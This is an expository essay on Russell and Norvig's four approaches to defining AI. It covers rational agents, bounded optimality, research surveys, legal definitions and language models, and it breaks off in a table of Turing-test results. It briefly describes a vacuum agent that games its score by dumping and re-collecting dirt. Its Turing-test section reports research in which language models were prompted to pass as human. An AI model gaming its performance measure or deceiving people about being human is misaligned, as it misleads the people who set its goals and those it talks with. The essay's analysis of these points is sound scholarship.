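# Russell and Norvig's Four Approaches to Defining AI and the Rational-Agent Approach

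## What are the four approaches to defining AI?

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (AIMA) is a university textbook by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google. The first edition came out in 1995 and the fourth, the latest, in 2020. More than 600 universities and colleges adopted the first edition. The current figure is 1,500 universities in 135 countries, according to *Stuart Russell*, a Munk Debates speaker biography.

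For many students, AIMA's opening chapter is the first serious answer to what AI is. The field had no agreed definition when Russell and Norvig began writing. Krafft and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, quote the AI researcher Philip Agre's view that this lack probably helped the field to grow. Russell and Norvig collected definitions from eight other books and sorted them into four approaches. They then picked one, acting rationally, and built the rest of the book around it. Other writers still use the scheme. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) presents it on its first pages as the standard way to organize the field.

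The four approaches come from combining two distinctions. The first is whether a definition concerns thought processes and reasoning or behaviour. The second is whether a system succeeds by matching human performance or by meeting an ideal standard that Russell and Norvig call rationality, which roughly means doing the right thing given what the system knows.

Russell and Norvig use "rational" in a technical sense. They explain in a footnote that distinguishing human from rational behaviour implies only that people are imperfect, not that they are insane or emotionally unstable. For example, most people who know all the rules of chess are not grandmasters, and psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman have catalogued systematic errors in human reasoning.

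The third edition (2009) has the fullest version of the table, with eight quotations from books by Haugeland, Bellman, Charniak and McDermott, Winston, Kurzweil, Rich and Knight, Poole and colleagues, and Nilsson.

| | Standard: human performance | Standard: ideal rationality |
|---|---|---|
| **About thought** | **Thinking humanly** <br> "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense" (Haugeland, 1985) <br> automating "activities that we associate with human thinking" (Bellman, 1978) | **Thinking rationally** <br> "the study of mental faculties through the use of computational models" (Charniak and McDermott, 1985) <br> "computations that make it possible to perceive, reason, and act" (Winston, 1992) |
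| **About behaviour** | **Acting humanly** <br> machines for "functions that require intelligence when performed by people" (Kurzweil, 1990) <br> programming computers for tasks where, "at the moment, people are better" (Rich and Knight, 1991) | **Acting rationally** <br> "the study of the design of intelligent agents" (Poole and colleagues, 1998) <br> "intelligent behavior in artifacts" (Nilsson, 1998) |

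Sorting the definitions took some judgement. Winston's is in the "thinking" row although it ends with the word "act". Nilsson's book is under acting rationally, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry cites the same book for the view that AI aims to pass the Turing test, which would put the book under acting humanly.

The choice of standard also determines what kind of work a researcher does. Matching humans requires finding out what they do, so the human-centered approaches are partly empirical science, with hypotheses and observations. The rational approaches use mathematics and engineering. In *Computational Intelligence*, Jordan and Russell similarly distinguish AI as the engineering of intelligent machines from AI as the computational modelling of human intelligence. Russell and Norvig remark that the two camps have both disparaged and helped each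 other.

A chess program illustrates the differences. The British mathematician Alan Turing wrote one before any computer could run it, and played by working through the instructions himself. Whether such a program is good depends on which of the four standards its builder has in mind.

### Acting humanly

This approach aims for behaviour that passes for a person's. Its method comes from a 1950 paper in which Turing proposed replacing the question "Can a machine think?" with a test. A human interrogator asks written questions, and the computer passes if the interrogator cannot tell whether the written answers come from a person or a computer. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a woman and a computer sit in separate sealed rooms, and the computer passes if the judge does no better than chance at saying which room each is in. The idea is older than computers,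 as Descartes argued in 1637 that a machine built to look human could be detected because it could never arrange its words to suit whatever someone said to it.

AIMA treats the test mainly as a list of things to build. To pass it, a computer would need four capabilities:

- natural language processing, so that it can converse in English or another human language
- knowledge representation, for keeping hold of facts, including those it picks up from the interrogator
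- automated reasoning, for working out answers and further conclusions from those facts
- machine learning, for coping with unfamiliar situations and spotting patterns

Turing deliberately left out physical contact because he thought simulating a person's body was irrelevant to intelligence. Other researchers proposed a "total Turing test" that includes it, which also requires computer vision to perceive objects and robotics to move them and get about. These two disciplines and the four required by the original test make up most of AI, and Russell and Norvig credit Turing with designing a test that stayed relevant for decades.

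Russell and Norvig do not think that passing the Turing test is a good research goal. As late as 2020, they wrote that AI researchers had put little effort into it, preferring to study the principles underlying intelligence. They compare this to flight, which people achieved once they stopped copying birds and learned aerodynamics. They add that no aeronautics textbook defines the field's goal as building machines that fly "so exactly like pigeons that they can fool even other pigeons."

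*Artificial Intelligence*, a set of Simon Fraser University lecture slides for a course based on AIMA, includes the objections that the Turing test can't be reliably reproduced or analysed mathematically, that it rewards deception, and that a program can be very useful without passing it. The slides offer the Winograd challenge as an alternative. For example, a machine is told that a trumpet would not fit into a suitcase because "it" was too large, and is asked which object was too large. People answer such questions at once, and bluffing does not help a machine answer them.

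A chess program succeeds by this standard if its opponent, playing through a screen, cannot tell it from a human player. A program that never blundered, or that answered every move after exactly two seconds, would fail. The builder would have to add plausible mistakes and hesitations for the program to pass, even though they would make it worse at chess.

### Thinking humanly

A researcher who wants the machine to reach its moves the way a person does, and not only to fool the opponent, needs a theory of how people think. AIMA's third edition gives three ways to get one: introspection (catching one's own thoughts as they go by), psychological experiments (observing a person in action), and brain imaging (observing the brain in action). Once the theory is precise enough, a programmer can write it as a program. If the program's inputs and outputs match human behaviour, this is some evidence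 that people use similar mechanisms.

The standard example is the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. GPS worked backwards from a goal, looking for something that would bring the goal about, then for something that would bring that about, until it reached a step it could take immediately. Russell and Norvig point out that Aristotle had described this procedure some 2,300 years earlier, in a passage on how people deliberate about means. Newell and Simon wanted GPS to reason as people do, as well as get the right answers, so they compared its reasoning steps with those of human subjects working on the same problems. A correct answer reached by steps unlike a person's would have counted against the program as a model of the mind.

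This approach grew into cognitive science, which combines computer models with experimental psychology. Russell and Norvig's reservation about it is partly practical, because real cognitive science needs experiments on people or animals and they assume that their reader has only a computer. They also recall an early confusion, when researchers would argue that an algorithm did well on a task and must therefore be a good model of human performance, or the reverse. Separating the two claims helped both AI and cognitive science to move faster. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a work on AI in video games, raises the more basic concern that the science of human cognition is still too incomplete and fragmented to settle what thinking humanly would be.

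The test for the chess program is now how it chooses its moves rather than which moves it chooses. A researcher might ask club players to think aloud over a position, write down which moves they consider and in what order, and compare the program's trace with the transcript. A program that examines millions of positions fails this comparison even if it chooses the same move as the players.

### Thinking rationally

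The "laws of thought" approach, as AIMA calls it, belongs to the rational column and concerns how anyone ought to reason rather than how people do. Aristotle was among the first to try to write down "right thinking". His syllogisms are patterns of argument that always give true conclusions from true premises, such as "Socrates is a man; all men are mortal; therefore, Socrates is mortal." Luger's *AI: Early History and Applications* explains that Aristotle called logic an "instrument" because he thought the study of thought itself lay at the basis of all knowledge. In the nineteenth century, George Boole and Gottlob Frege turned logic into a precise notation for statements about objects and the relations among them. By 1965, programs could in principle solve any solvable problem in that notation, although a program might run forever if the problem had no solution. Researchers in the logicist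 tradition hope to build intelligent systems on such programs.

Russell and Norvig see two main obstacles to the "laws of thought" approach. First, informal knowledge is hard to put into logical notation, especially when it is less than certain. A doctor's sense that a rash is probably harmless, for example, does not translate easily into a statement that is either true or false. Second, solving a problem in principle is very different from solving it in practice. Without guidance on which reasoning steps to try first, even a modest number of facts can exhaust any computer's resources. The second edition put that number at a few dozen, and the third at a few hundred.

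Chess avoids the first obstacle, since its rules are exact and both players see the whole board, but it runs into the second. A program that thinks rationally would derive its conclusions from the rules and the position by valid steps, and it would succeed by proving that a move forces checkmate whatever the reply. A computer can find such proofs when only a few pieces are left, but not from the opening position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an algorithm for unbeatable chess is easy to specify but infeasible to run. Because its time is limited, the program has to choose a move without a proof.

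### Acting rationally

The fourth approach, acting rationally, judges a system by what it does. In AIMA, an agent is something that acts. The word comes from the Latin *agere*, to do, and does not imply acting on somebody else's behalf, as an estate agent does. *Artificial Intelligence*, a later textbook from Cambridge University Press, gives examples of agents ranging from worms and thermostats to companies and countries. Russell and Norvig expect a computer agent to do more than an ordinary program: operate autonomously, perceive its environment, persist over time, adapt to change, and pursue goals. A rational agent takes the action that leads to the best outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, it takes the action whose possible outcomes are best on average, weighted by their probability.

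The rational-agent approach uses tools from mathematics and engineering, especially decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty. Always doing the right thing is infeasible in a complicated environment because it would take too much computation. Russell and Norvig keep perfect rationality as a starting point for analysis.

A chess program meets this standard to the extent that it gets good results. It may search, rely on patterns learned from old games, or look up stored opening moves. It doesn't have to pass for a person, reach its moves the way a person would, or prove that they are correct. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, it did well by this standard without needing to meet the other three.

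### How the wording changed between editions

Russell and Norvig's textbook emphasized agents from the first edition, whose jacket called it "the intelligent agent book", according to a *Book Review* in *AI Magazine* (Pollack, 1995). Martha Pollack, a computer scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, had taught from preprints for two years and thought the book terrific, mostly for reasons unconnected with agents. She accepted the preface's claim that AI is about building agents that perceive their environment and act in it, but when she quoted the claim she inserted "intelligent and/or rational and/or human-like" before "actions". Defining AI in terms of agents therefore leaves open whether the definition belongs in the human or the rational column.

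The early editions used longer headings. In the second edition (2003), the four cells were headed "Systems that think like humans", "Systems that act like humans", "Systems that think rationally" and "Systems that act rationally", with the same eight quotations as in the third. The first edition must have had a slightly different set, because Krafft and colleagues describe a classification into the same four kinds of system based on eight textbooks from 1978 to 1993, whereas two of the later quotations, from Poole and colleagues and from Nilsson, date from 1998. Both are in the cell for acting rationally, so they must have replaced earlier quotations there. One of those was probably from a 1993 textbook by Luger and Stubblefield, who defined AI as a branch of computer science concerned with "the automation of intelligent behavior". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses their definition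 as the example for this cell.

The third edition shortened the headings to phrases like "Thinking Humanly". It also describes a computer agent as one that can "create and pursue goals", whereas the second edition described it as capable of "taking on another's goals".

For the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig dropped the table and all eight quotations. They explain the two dimensions in a paragraph, note that all four combinations have had adherents and research programmes, and discuss them in the same order as before. The treatment of thinking rationally changed most. Uncertain knowledge had been an obstacle for the logicists, and the new text fills that gap with probability theory, which lets a reasoner go from raw perception to an understanding of the world and then to predictions about the future. Probability theory does not explain what to do next, and for that, Russell and Norvig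 write, "we need a theory of rational action."

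## Why does the book choose the rational agent?

Russell and Norvig set out their theory of rational action in AIMA's second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*. They define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person has eyes and ears for sensors, and hands and a voice for actuators. A robot might have cameras and motors, while a program might receive keystrokes and network packets and write to a screen. Russell and Norvig intend the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. One could call a pocket calculator an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

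### From percepts to a score

A percept is what the agent perceives at one moment, and its percept sequence is everything it has perceived so far. The agent's choice of action can depend on the whole sequence, but not on anything it hasn't perceived. A table listing every possible percept sequence and the action that follows it would therefore describe the agent's behaviour completely. Mathematically, this table is the agent function, f. The agent program is the code that produces those actions on a physical machine. The table may be infinite even when the program is a few lines long.

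The chapter's running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One simple agent function is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

Judging whether this is a good agent function requires a performance measure, U. The agent's actions take the environment through a sequence of states, and U assigns that sequence a score. The score depends on the environment rather than the agent's opinion of its own performance, because otherwise an agent could achieve a perfect score by deluding itself. Russell and Norvig give the example of people who fail to get a Nobel Prize and decide that they never wanted one. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, treat U as external to the agent. U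 defines the problem the designer has to solve, and the agent need not contain a representation of U.

The designer also has to say where the agent will operate. Russell and Subramanian specify an environment by its starting state, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for what the agent perceives in each state. Since designers seldom know exactly which environment their agent will face, E stands for a class of environments, each with a probability. For the vacuum cleaner, E could contain every starting arrangement of dirt. Russell's formula for perfect rationality is then:

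f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E, U)

Here V(f, E, U) is the average score, according to U, of an agent with function f across the environments in E, weighted by their probabilities. "Argmax" over f means the agent function with the highest average out of all possible ones. A perfectly rational agent behaves according to f_opt.

Whether an action is rational depends on the performance measure, the agent's prior knowledge of the environment, the actions available to it, and its percept sequence to date. It does not depend on the action's outcome. Russell and Norvig imagine a pedestrian who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, sees no traffic, and starts to cross. A cargo door then falls off a passing airliner and kills the pedestrian. Crossing was still rational, because a rational agent maximizes expected performance, and only an omniscient agent could maximize actual performance.

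An agent can still be irrational when it acts on ignorance it could have avoided. An agent that crosses a busy road without looking has not perceived the approaching truck, but crossing blind is too risky, and looking first would have improved its expected score. Gathering information is therefore part of being rational, and so is learning. The sphex wasp shows what happens without learning. It drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes inside to check that all is well. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will repeat this dozens of times.

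### What the vacuum cleaner should be scored on

Whether the simple vacuum cleaner is rational depends on U. Suppose it earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, it knows the layout, and clean squares stay clean. Then no agent has a higher expected score, and AIMA leaves the proof as an exercise. Now suppose it also loses a point for each move. Once both squares are clean, it keeps going back and forth, earning two points a step and losing one, so it ends up with about half the score of a cleaner that stops. The cleaner that stops needs a memory, because it perceives only one square at a time and can't see that the other is clean.

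In another of the book's exercises, in aimacode's *Artificial Intelligence AIMA Exercises*, students must show that when the score covers only a limited number of steps, the rational action can depend on the time. For example, if one step remains and each move loses a point, the agent has no reason to visit the other square because it would have no time left to clean it.

A more serious problem arises if the designer scores the agent on how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A rational agent can maximize this score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor, and cleaning it up again. In the first edition, Russell and Norvig put a version of this warning in a footnote, where the agent brings in a load of dirt each morning. They explained that this measure is tempting because weighing the collected dirt is easier than measuring how clean a floor is, and warned that "you often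 get what you ask for". The third edition puts the warning in the main text and omits the word "often".

The book's rule is to design a performance measure according to what one wants in the environment, rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. Under this rule, a designer who wants a clean floor awards points for the clean floor itself rather than for collecting dirt, which is only the behaviour the designer expects to produce it.

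Following the rule can still leave open which behavior is better. A cleaner that does a mediocre job all the time can achieve the same average cleanliness as one that works energetically and takes long breaks. Russell and Norvig compare this to the choice between an economy where everyone lives in moderate poverty and one where some people live in plenty and others are very poor. They leave the answer to "the diligent reader".

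### The two arguments for rational agents

AIMA's opening chapter, *Introduction*, gives two reasons for preferring the rational-agent approach to the other three. The rational-agent approach is more general than the "laws of thought" approach, and it is better suited to scientific development than approaches based on human behaviour or thought.

The book argues that the rational-agent approach is more general because correct inference is only one way to act well. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away by reflex, which usually works better than a slower action taken after careful thought. In other situations, no action is provably correct, but the agent must still act. Russell and Subramanian likewise judge agents by what they do, partly to leave room for researchers such as Rodney Brooks, who held that systems can do the right thing without planning or logical reasoning.

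Jordan and Russell describe what can go wrong when researchers study reasoning in isolation. Some early medical expert systems took a complete list of symptoms and returned the most likely diagnosis. But a doctor also has to decide what to find out next, and the goal is to cure the patient. This may mean treating an unlikely but dangerous condition before a likely but harmless one.

I think this argument works against thinking rationally, but it has little force against the two human-centered approaches.

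People pull their hands away from hot stoves by reflex, so a machine that faithfully imitated people would have that reflex as well as the ability to reason.

The book also argues that rationality is easier to study scientifically than human behaviour. Rationality has a mathematical definition, and designers can sometimes work back from it to an agent that provably meets it, as in the vacuum-cleaner exercise, while human behaviour is well adapted to one specific environment and is defined only as the sum of what humans do. Jordan and Russell similarly contrast the Turing test's informal notion of intelligence with rational agency, which they call a first pass at a formal specification. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, adds that much of what people do is an accident of evolution, and that there is no reason to assume a human brain is the best possible design.

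Tractability is not a reason to prefer rational agents over thinking rationally, because logic and probability theory are just as mathematical as decision theory. It is also irrelevant to cognitive scientists, who can't learn how people think by studying an ideal agent that is easier to prove theorems about. Together, the two arguments make a good case for rational agents as an engineering goal, but they don't show that the other approaches are wrong about what AI is.

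Russell and Norvig also describe the standard of rationality as "completely general". The formula does work for any U and any E, but it gives no answer until someone supplies both, and the theory does not determine which ones to supply. The same vacuum cleaner is rational or irrational depending on whether it loses a point for each move. Any behaviour is rational under some performance measure, since a measure can give full marks to whatever sequence of states the behaviour produces. The theory is general because it leaves the designer to decide what is worth achieving. Researchers who try to imitate people can at least observe their target.

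### Why perfect rationality is out of reach

The formula for f_opt has no term for the machine that runs the agent. A real agent needs time to choose an action, and the world may change in the meantime. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible for a machine if some program running on that machine produces the right actions at the right times. Feasibility is stricter than computability, which only requires a program to produce the answer eventually. In non-trivial environments, f_opt is usually not feasible.

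A chess program that tried to prove its move was best, for example, would lose on time under tournament rules. Russell points out that we can't maximize utility even on a chessboard, which is a tiny and fully observable slice of the real world. Jordan and Russell ask what an agent should do "if it cannot possibly compute the right thing to do".

Herbert Simon had raised the problem in economics decades earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon introduced that term in the 1950s as part of a call to replace economists' assumption of perfect rationality with a conception suited to agents with limited cognitive abilities. He mainly studied "satisficing", or deliberating until one finds a solution that meets a preset standard. Russell and Subramanian consider this useful for describing real agents but note that it did not lead to a general theory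 of how to design them. They discuss three alternatives to perfect rationality.

A system with calculative rationality eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started deliberating. A chess program of this kind chooses the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. Russell and Subramanian argue that AI theory had mostly aimed at this standard and that, as a result, people building practical systems often ignored the theory and relied on trial and error.

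Metalevel rationality takes into account the time and computation that thinking requires. For each decision, the agent finds the best combination of computations to perform and action to take. Human chess players do something like this when they don't work out how they would win if their opponent made a stupid reply. Russell applied an approximate version to game-playing programs and reports very good results. The full version has the original problem too, because deciding what to think about also takes computation and is often harder than the decision itself. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) likewise treats the optimal selection of computations as intractable and proposes an algorithm that learns to approximate it.

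### Bounded optimality

Russell's preferred answer is bounded optimality, which he developed with Subramanian and restated in 1997 and 2016. It concerns which program a designer should install, instead of which action or computation the agent should choose. The time a program takes matters, according to an essay in the online magazine Edge, because deciding to pull a pedestrian out of a car's path isn't very useful if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

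Any real machine M has finite speed and memory, so it can run only a finite number of programs. At least one of them must do as well as or better than all the others. In symbols, where P ranges over the programs that can run on M:

P_opt = argmax_P V(Agent(P, M), E, U)

Agent(P, M) is the agent function that results from running P on M, including any delays. The formula is the same as the one for perfect rationality, except that the search covers only programs M can run. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory. The number of possible programs is two to the power of about 67 million. Most of them can't play legal chess, but one or more must have the best expected results under tournament conditions, though Russell and Subramanian don't identify which.

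As a simpler example, suppose a machine can run only two programs. Program A finds the best available action, worth 10, in five seconds. Program B finds an action worth 8 in one second. Each second of delay reduces the action's value by 1.5.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the action | 10 | 8 |
| Cost of the delay | 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Net value | 2.5 | 6.5 |

B is the bounded-optimal program, even though A finds the better action. A perfectly rational agent would take the action worth 10 immediately, but neither program can do that. A is calculatively rational and does worse as a result. An agent that stopped to work out which program to run would also lose value through the delay. If the comparison took two seconds, B's net value would fall from 6.5 to 3.5. A designer can avoid this loss by installing B in advance.

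On a computer three times as fast, the two programs would tie at 7.5, and on anything faster A would win. The result also depends on how delay affects value. Russell and Subramanian prove that when value falls at a fixed rate with delay, as it does here, the best decision procedure in a set is the one with the highest value after subtracting the loss from delay. When there is a known deadline instead, the best is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.

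If the deadline is unpredictable, running several procedures in sequence can be better than running one, because the agent has a rough answer ready if time runs out. Russell and Subramanian tested this on a simulated mail sorter, which had to read the zip code on each letter before the next one arrived. Slower neural networks read the codes more accurately. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, an optimized sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

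Bounded optimality also narrows the gap between the human and rational standards. Russell observes that many people now reinterpret evidence of human irrationality as evidence that the brain runs a program well suited to its limited hardware, but he adds that this works "if you make enough assumptions". A researcher who is free to choose the environment, the performance measure and the hardware limits can make almost any mistake look optimal.

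The main practical difficulty is finding the best program. The definition implies that one exists, but a designer can't test two to the power of 67 million candidates. Russell and Subramanian prove their results for simple agents that run a fixed sequence of procedures. They expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for a wider range of programs, so they suggest a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets this standard if giving it a machine faster by some constant factor would let it do at least as well as any rival in sufficiently complex environments. Russell and Subramanian leave open how the idea applies to agents that learn, which may have to keep rewriting themselves as their programs become obsolete.

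Both formulas take the performance measure U as given, so limiting the search to feasible programs does not correct a bad measure, and neither would solving the search problem. If the designer scores a vacuum cleaner on the dirt it collects, and the best way for its hardware to raise that score is to dump the dirt and collect it again, the bounded-optimal program will do that.

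## How well does the classification fit research, law and current systems?

Russell and Norvig list four goals that AI researchers might have but don't count how many researchers have each one. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney tried to in *That's AI?* (2003), using 996 works that AIMA cites. She put 987 of them under ideal thinking or behaviour. Only 27 were directly consistent with building machines that behave like people, which she considered the most common expectation of AI. Sweeney thought this mismatch crippled attempts to measure the field's progress.

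The two counts add up to 1,014, so at least 18 works must be in both. The sample is a bigger problem, because Russell and Norvig favour rational agents and chose these works for a book about them. They had less reason to cite psychologists who model human thought. Sweeney also found that textbooks published only a few years apart had few references in common, which suggests that another book could have given a different result. Still, only an extremely skewed bibliography would turn an even split into 987 against 27.

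Krafft and colleagues surveyed researchers twice in 2019, recruiting mostly through AI mailing lists. In the first survey, 18 of the 98 participants accepted an invitation to write their own definition of AI. Two members of the team sorted these definitions by Russell and Norvig's scheme and put 72% in the rational column. In the second survey, 86 researchers chose between four sample definitions, one for each approach, and then between the approaches themselves. About two thirds preferred the rational column each time, a clear majority but much less lopsided than Sweeney's count.

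Policy documents compare AI with humans more often than AI researchers do. Krafft and colleagues examined 40 policy documents from governments, companies and other organisations, and found that 57% of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. As a check that didn't rely on judgement, they also searched for the word "human", which appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the AI researchers' own. This check is crude because it would also count a definition that mentions humans only as the people who set a machine's goals.

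Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions based on human abilities would direct lawmakers towards hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use. For example, 80% of the researchers in their first survey agreed that automated licence plate readers are AI, even though these systems don't behave like people. The concern still applies to licence plate readers, but it applies less to AI in general now that millions of people talk to chatbots, which a definition based on human behaviour easily covers.

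### How sharp are the four cells?

The two people who sorted the researchers' 18 definitions initially agreed on only 56% of them and settled the rest by discussion. They would have agreed on about 25% if they had chosen among the four cells at random, so the cells have some meaning, but two informed readers can easily disagree about where a definition belongs. Some of the disagreements may have been between thinking and acting within the same column, which would not change the 72% figure.

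For the policy documents, at least two of three coders agreed in 95% of cases, but this is an easier standard to meet. Three people choosing at random among four cells would produce at least one matching pair 62.5% of the time, and fifteen of the documents had no definition for the coders to disagree about.

The sample definitions in the second survey show why definitions of AI are hard to classify. Krafft and colleagues used a definition from Google, "AI is computer programming that learns and adapts", as an example of thinking rationally. It mentions neither reasoning nor an ideal standard, and a reader could as easily classify it as acting rationally.

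The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "quite plausible" that the table's four cells cover every definition of AI, but allows that this may be controversial. One test case is Allen Newell's 1973 proposal that AI should build machines that do well on intelligence tests. A 1960s program named ANALOGY had already solved geometric puzzles like those in such tests. The encyclopedia treats the proposal as a concrete version of Russell and Norvig's four goals. It isn't obvious which one, because the puzzles have correct answers but a good score is defined by how well people do on the test.

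Krafft and colleagues quote an early researcher's remark that "AI" is just a label for whatever computers can't yet do well. This is harder to classify because it refers neither to human performance nor to rationality. By this definition, a program would stop being AI once it worked. One could reply that the remark is a complaint about how people use the word rather than a research goal, and Russell and Norvig set out to classify goals.

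### Objections to the two distinctions

Research on planning is difficult to classify as either thinking or acting. Researchers usually test a planning program on its own, without a robot to carry out the plans, so the work looks like thinking. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that they intend, or at least hope, that their programs will become parts of systems that act.

The distinction between thinking and acting still holds if it concerns how to judge a system rather than which parts it has. For example, a plan can follow validly from all the information the planner has and still fail because a door is locked. The planner then succeeds if judged on its thinking but not on its results. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) connects this with philosophers' distinction between theoretical and practical rationality, and adds that rational behaviour is often easier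 to assess than rational reasoning because behaviour is easier to observe.

The AI researcher Pei Wang rejects the other distinction, between human and ideal standards, in "On Defining Artificial Intelligence" (2019). Wang assumes that all AI resembles the human mind in some respect and asks which one. A system might copy the brain's structure, reproduce people's behaviour, match their ability to solve hard problems, perform the same cognitive functions, or follow the same underlying principle. Rational agents fit best in the last category, so their resemblance to people is more abstract than that of systems that imitate people. Wang defines intelligence as adapting to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, a machine with unlimited time that always computes the best action is not a model of intelligence, whereas AIMA uses it as the starting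 point for analysis. Bounded optimality narrows this disagreement because it also includes the machine's limits in the definition.

Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University, criticizes both columns in *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) for treating an AI system as an isolated individual. She argues that this leaves out the people who build and use the system, the power they have over others, and how the system's actions change society. She draws on feminist theory and on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person's identity depends on relationships with others. Her version of the table adds social or collective reasoning alongside the human and rational standards, and change alongside thinking and acting. Under change, for example, the human-centered approach would aim to enhance people's performance rather than replace them.

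Rational-agent theory can accommodate part of this. The performance measure scores the whole environment, which may include other people, so a designer can penalise an agent for making them worse off. But the theory doesn't require this or specify who should choose the measure when the people affected disagree. Dignum is right that the table doesn't address these questions. They are mostly about how people should develop and use AI, though, and a definition can leave them open without being wrong about which systems are AI.

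### The four approaches in law

Russell and Norvig's wording has reached American law. Section 238(g) of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019 offers five definitions of AI, as Stanford Law School's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy* (2019) explains. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces the phrases closest to AIMA's, in the third and fifth. The matches in this table are approximate:

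| Definition in section 238(g) | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| 1. Performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or learns from experience | Acting rationally |
| 2. Solves tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action" | Acting humanly |
| 3. "designed to think or act like a human" | Thinking humanly and acting humanly |
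| 4. Techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task" | Thinking humanly, or unclear |
| 5. "designed to act rationally" | Acting rationally |

Thinking rationally is the only one of the four approaches without its own definition, so a program that proves theorems would have to qualify under one of the others, perhaps the fourth. The third definition gives "neural networks" as an example of systems that think or act like humans, although engineers often use them for jobs such as reading licence plates, where they want accuracy rather than resemblance to people. These oddities matter less than they would in a textbook, and the overlaps do no harm, because the list is meant to identify systems and a system has to meet only one of the five definitions.

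Congress apparently did not consider the list final. The same section required the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by August 2019, but in November of that year the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) reported that there was still no official government definition. The provisional list was still in use in April 2025, when the White House budget office issued a memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. The memorandum defines the term by reference to section 238(g), according to the law firm Covington (2025). Agencies must still list their uses of AI every year under that memorandum, according to *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026).

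International definitions have dropped the comparison with humans. In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Krafft and colleagues recommended this definition to policymakers because it covers existing systems and makes clear that people set the goals. A system that fits this definition is close to AIMA's rational agent, with people supplying the performance measure.

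In 2023 the OECD revised its definition of AI, replacing "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the new phrase. The OECD explained that a developer may program an objective directly, but an objective can also be implicit in a set of rules, and some systems can learn new objectives. The change makes it harder for a company to argue that its system isn't AI because nobody wrote its objective down. The definition also no longer assumes that people always know what objective a system is pursuing.

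Neither version requires the system to pursue its objectives well. AIMA's rational agent is a standard of success, but a legal definition must also cover systems that perform badly, since regulators want to cover a system that rejects good loan applicants by mistake. Dignum goes further and argues that regulation should depend on outcomes. She writes that if a system wrongly identifies someone, it does not matter whether the system is "AI".

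### Where language models fit

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained in a way that spans both columns. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human-written text. It does well by continuing a text as the human author did, including the author's mistakes, which is close to acting humanly. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Either way, the aim is now a high score rather than resemblance to a person, which is close to acting rationally.

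The two stages can reward different answers. If most people give the same wrong answer to a puzzle, pretraining rewards the model for predicting that answer, while a check for correctness penalises it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models appear irrational in experiments because researchers judge them by measures that differ from their training goals, not because they fail at those goals. In the previous section's notation, the trainer and the experimenter use different performance measures, U.

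Language models are harder to place on the other dimension. Many now write out intermediate steps before answering, and a researcher could compare those steps with a person's or check them for logical errors. But if a model is trained only on whether its final answer is correct, the training does not directly reward humanlike reasoning, or even valid reasoning.

None of this refutes the classification, because a single system can serve several goals, as the chess program showed. But it means the table is more useful for working out what someone means when they claim that one of today's systems succeeds than for sorting those systems.

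### Machines that pass the Turing test

Language models have also revived the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) describe experiments whose first results they released in 2025. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to decide which was the person. In total, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers played 1,023 games.

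Some models received only background information and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants and GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. Guessing would produce a rate of 50%.

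| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
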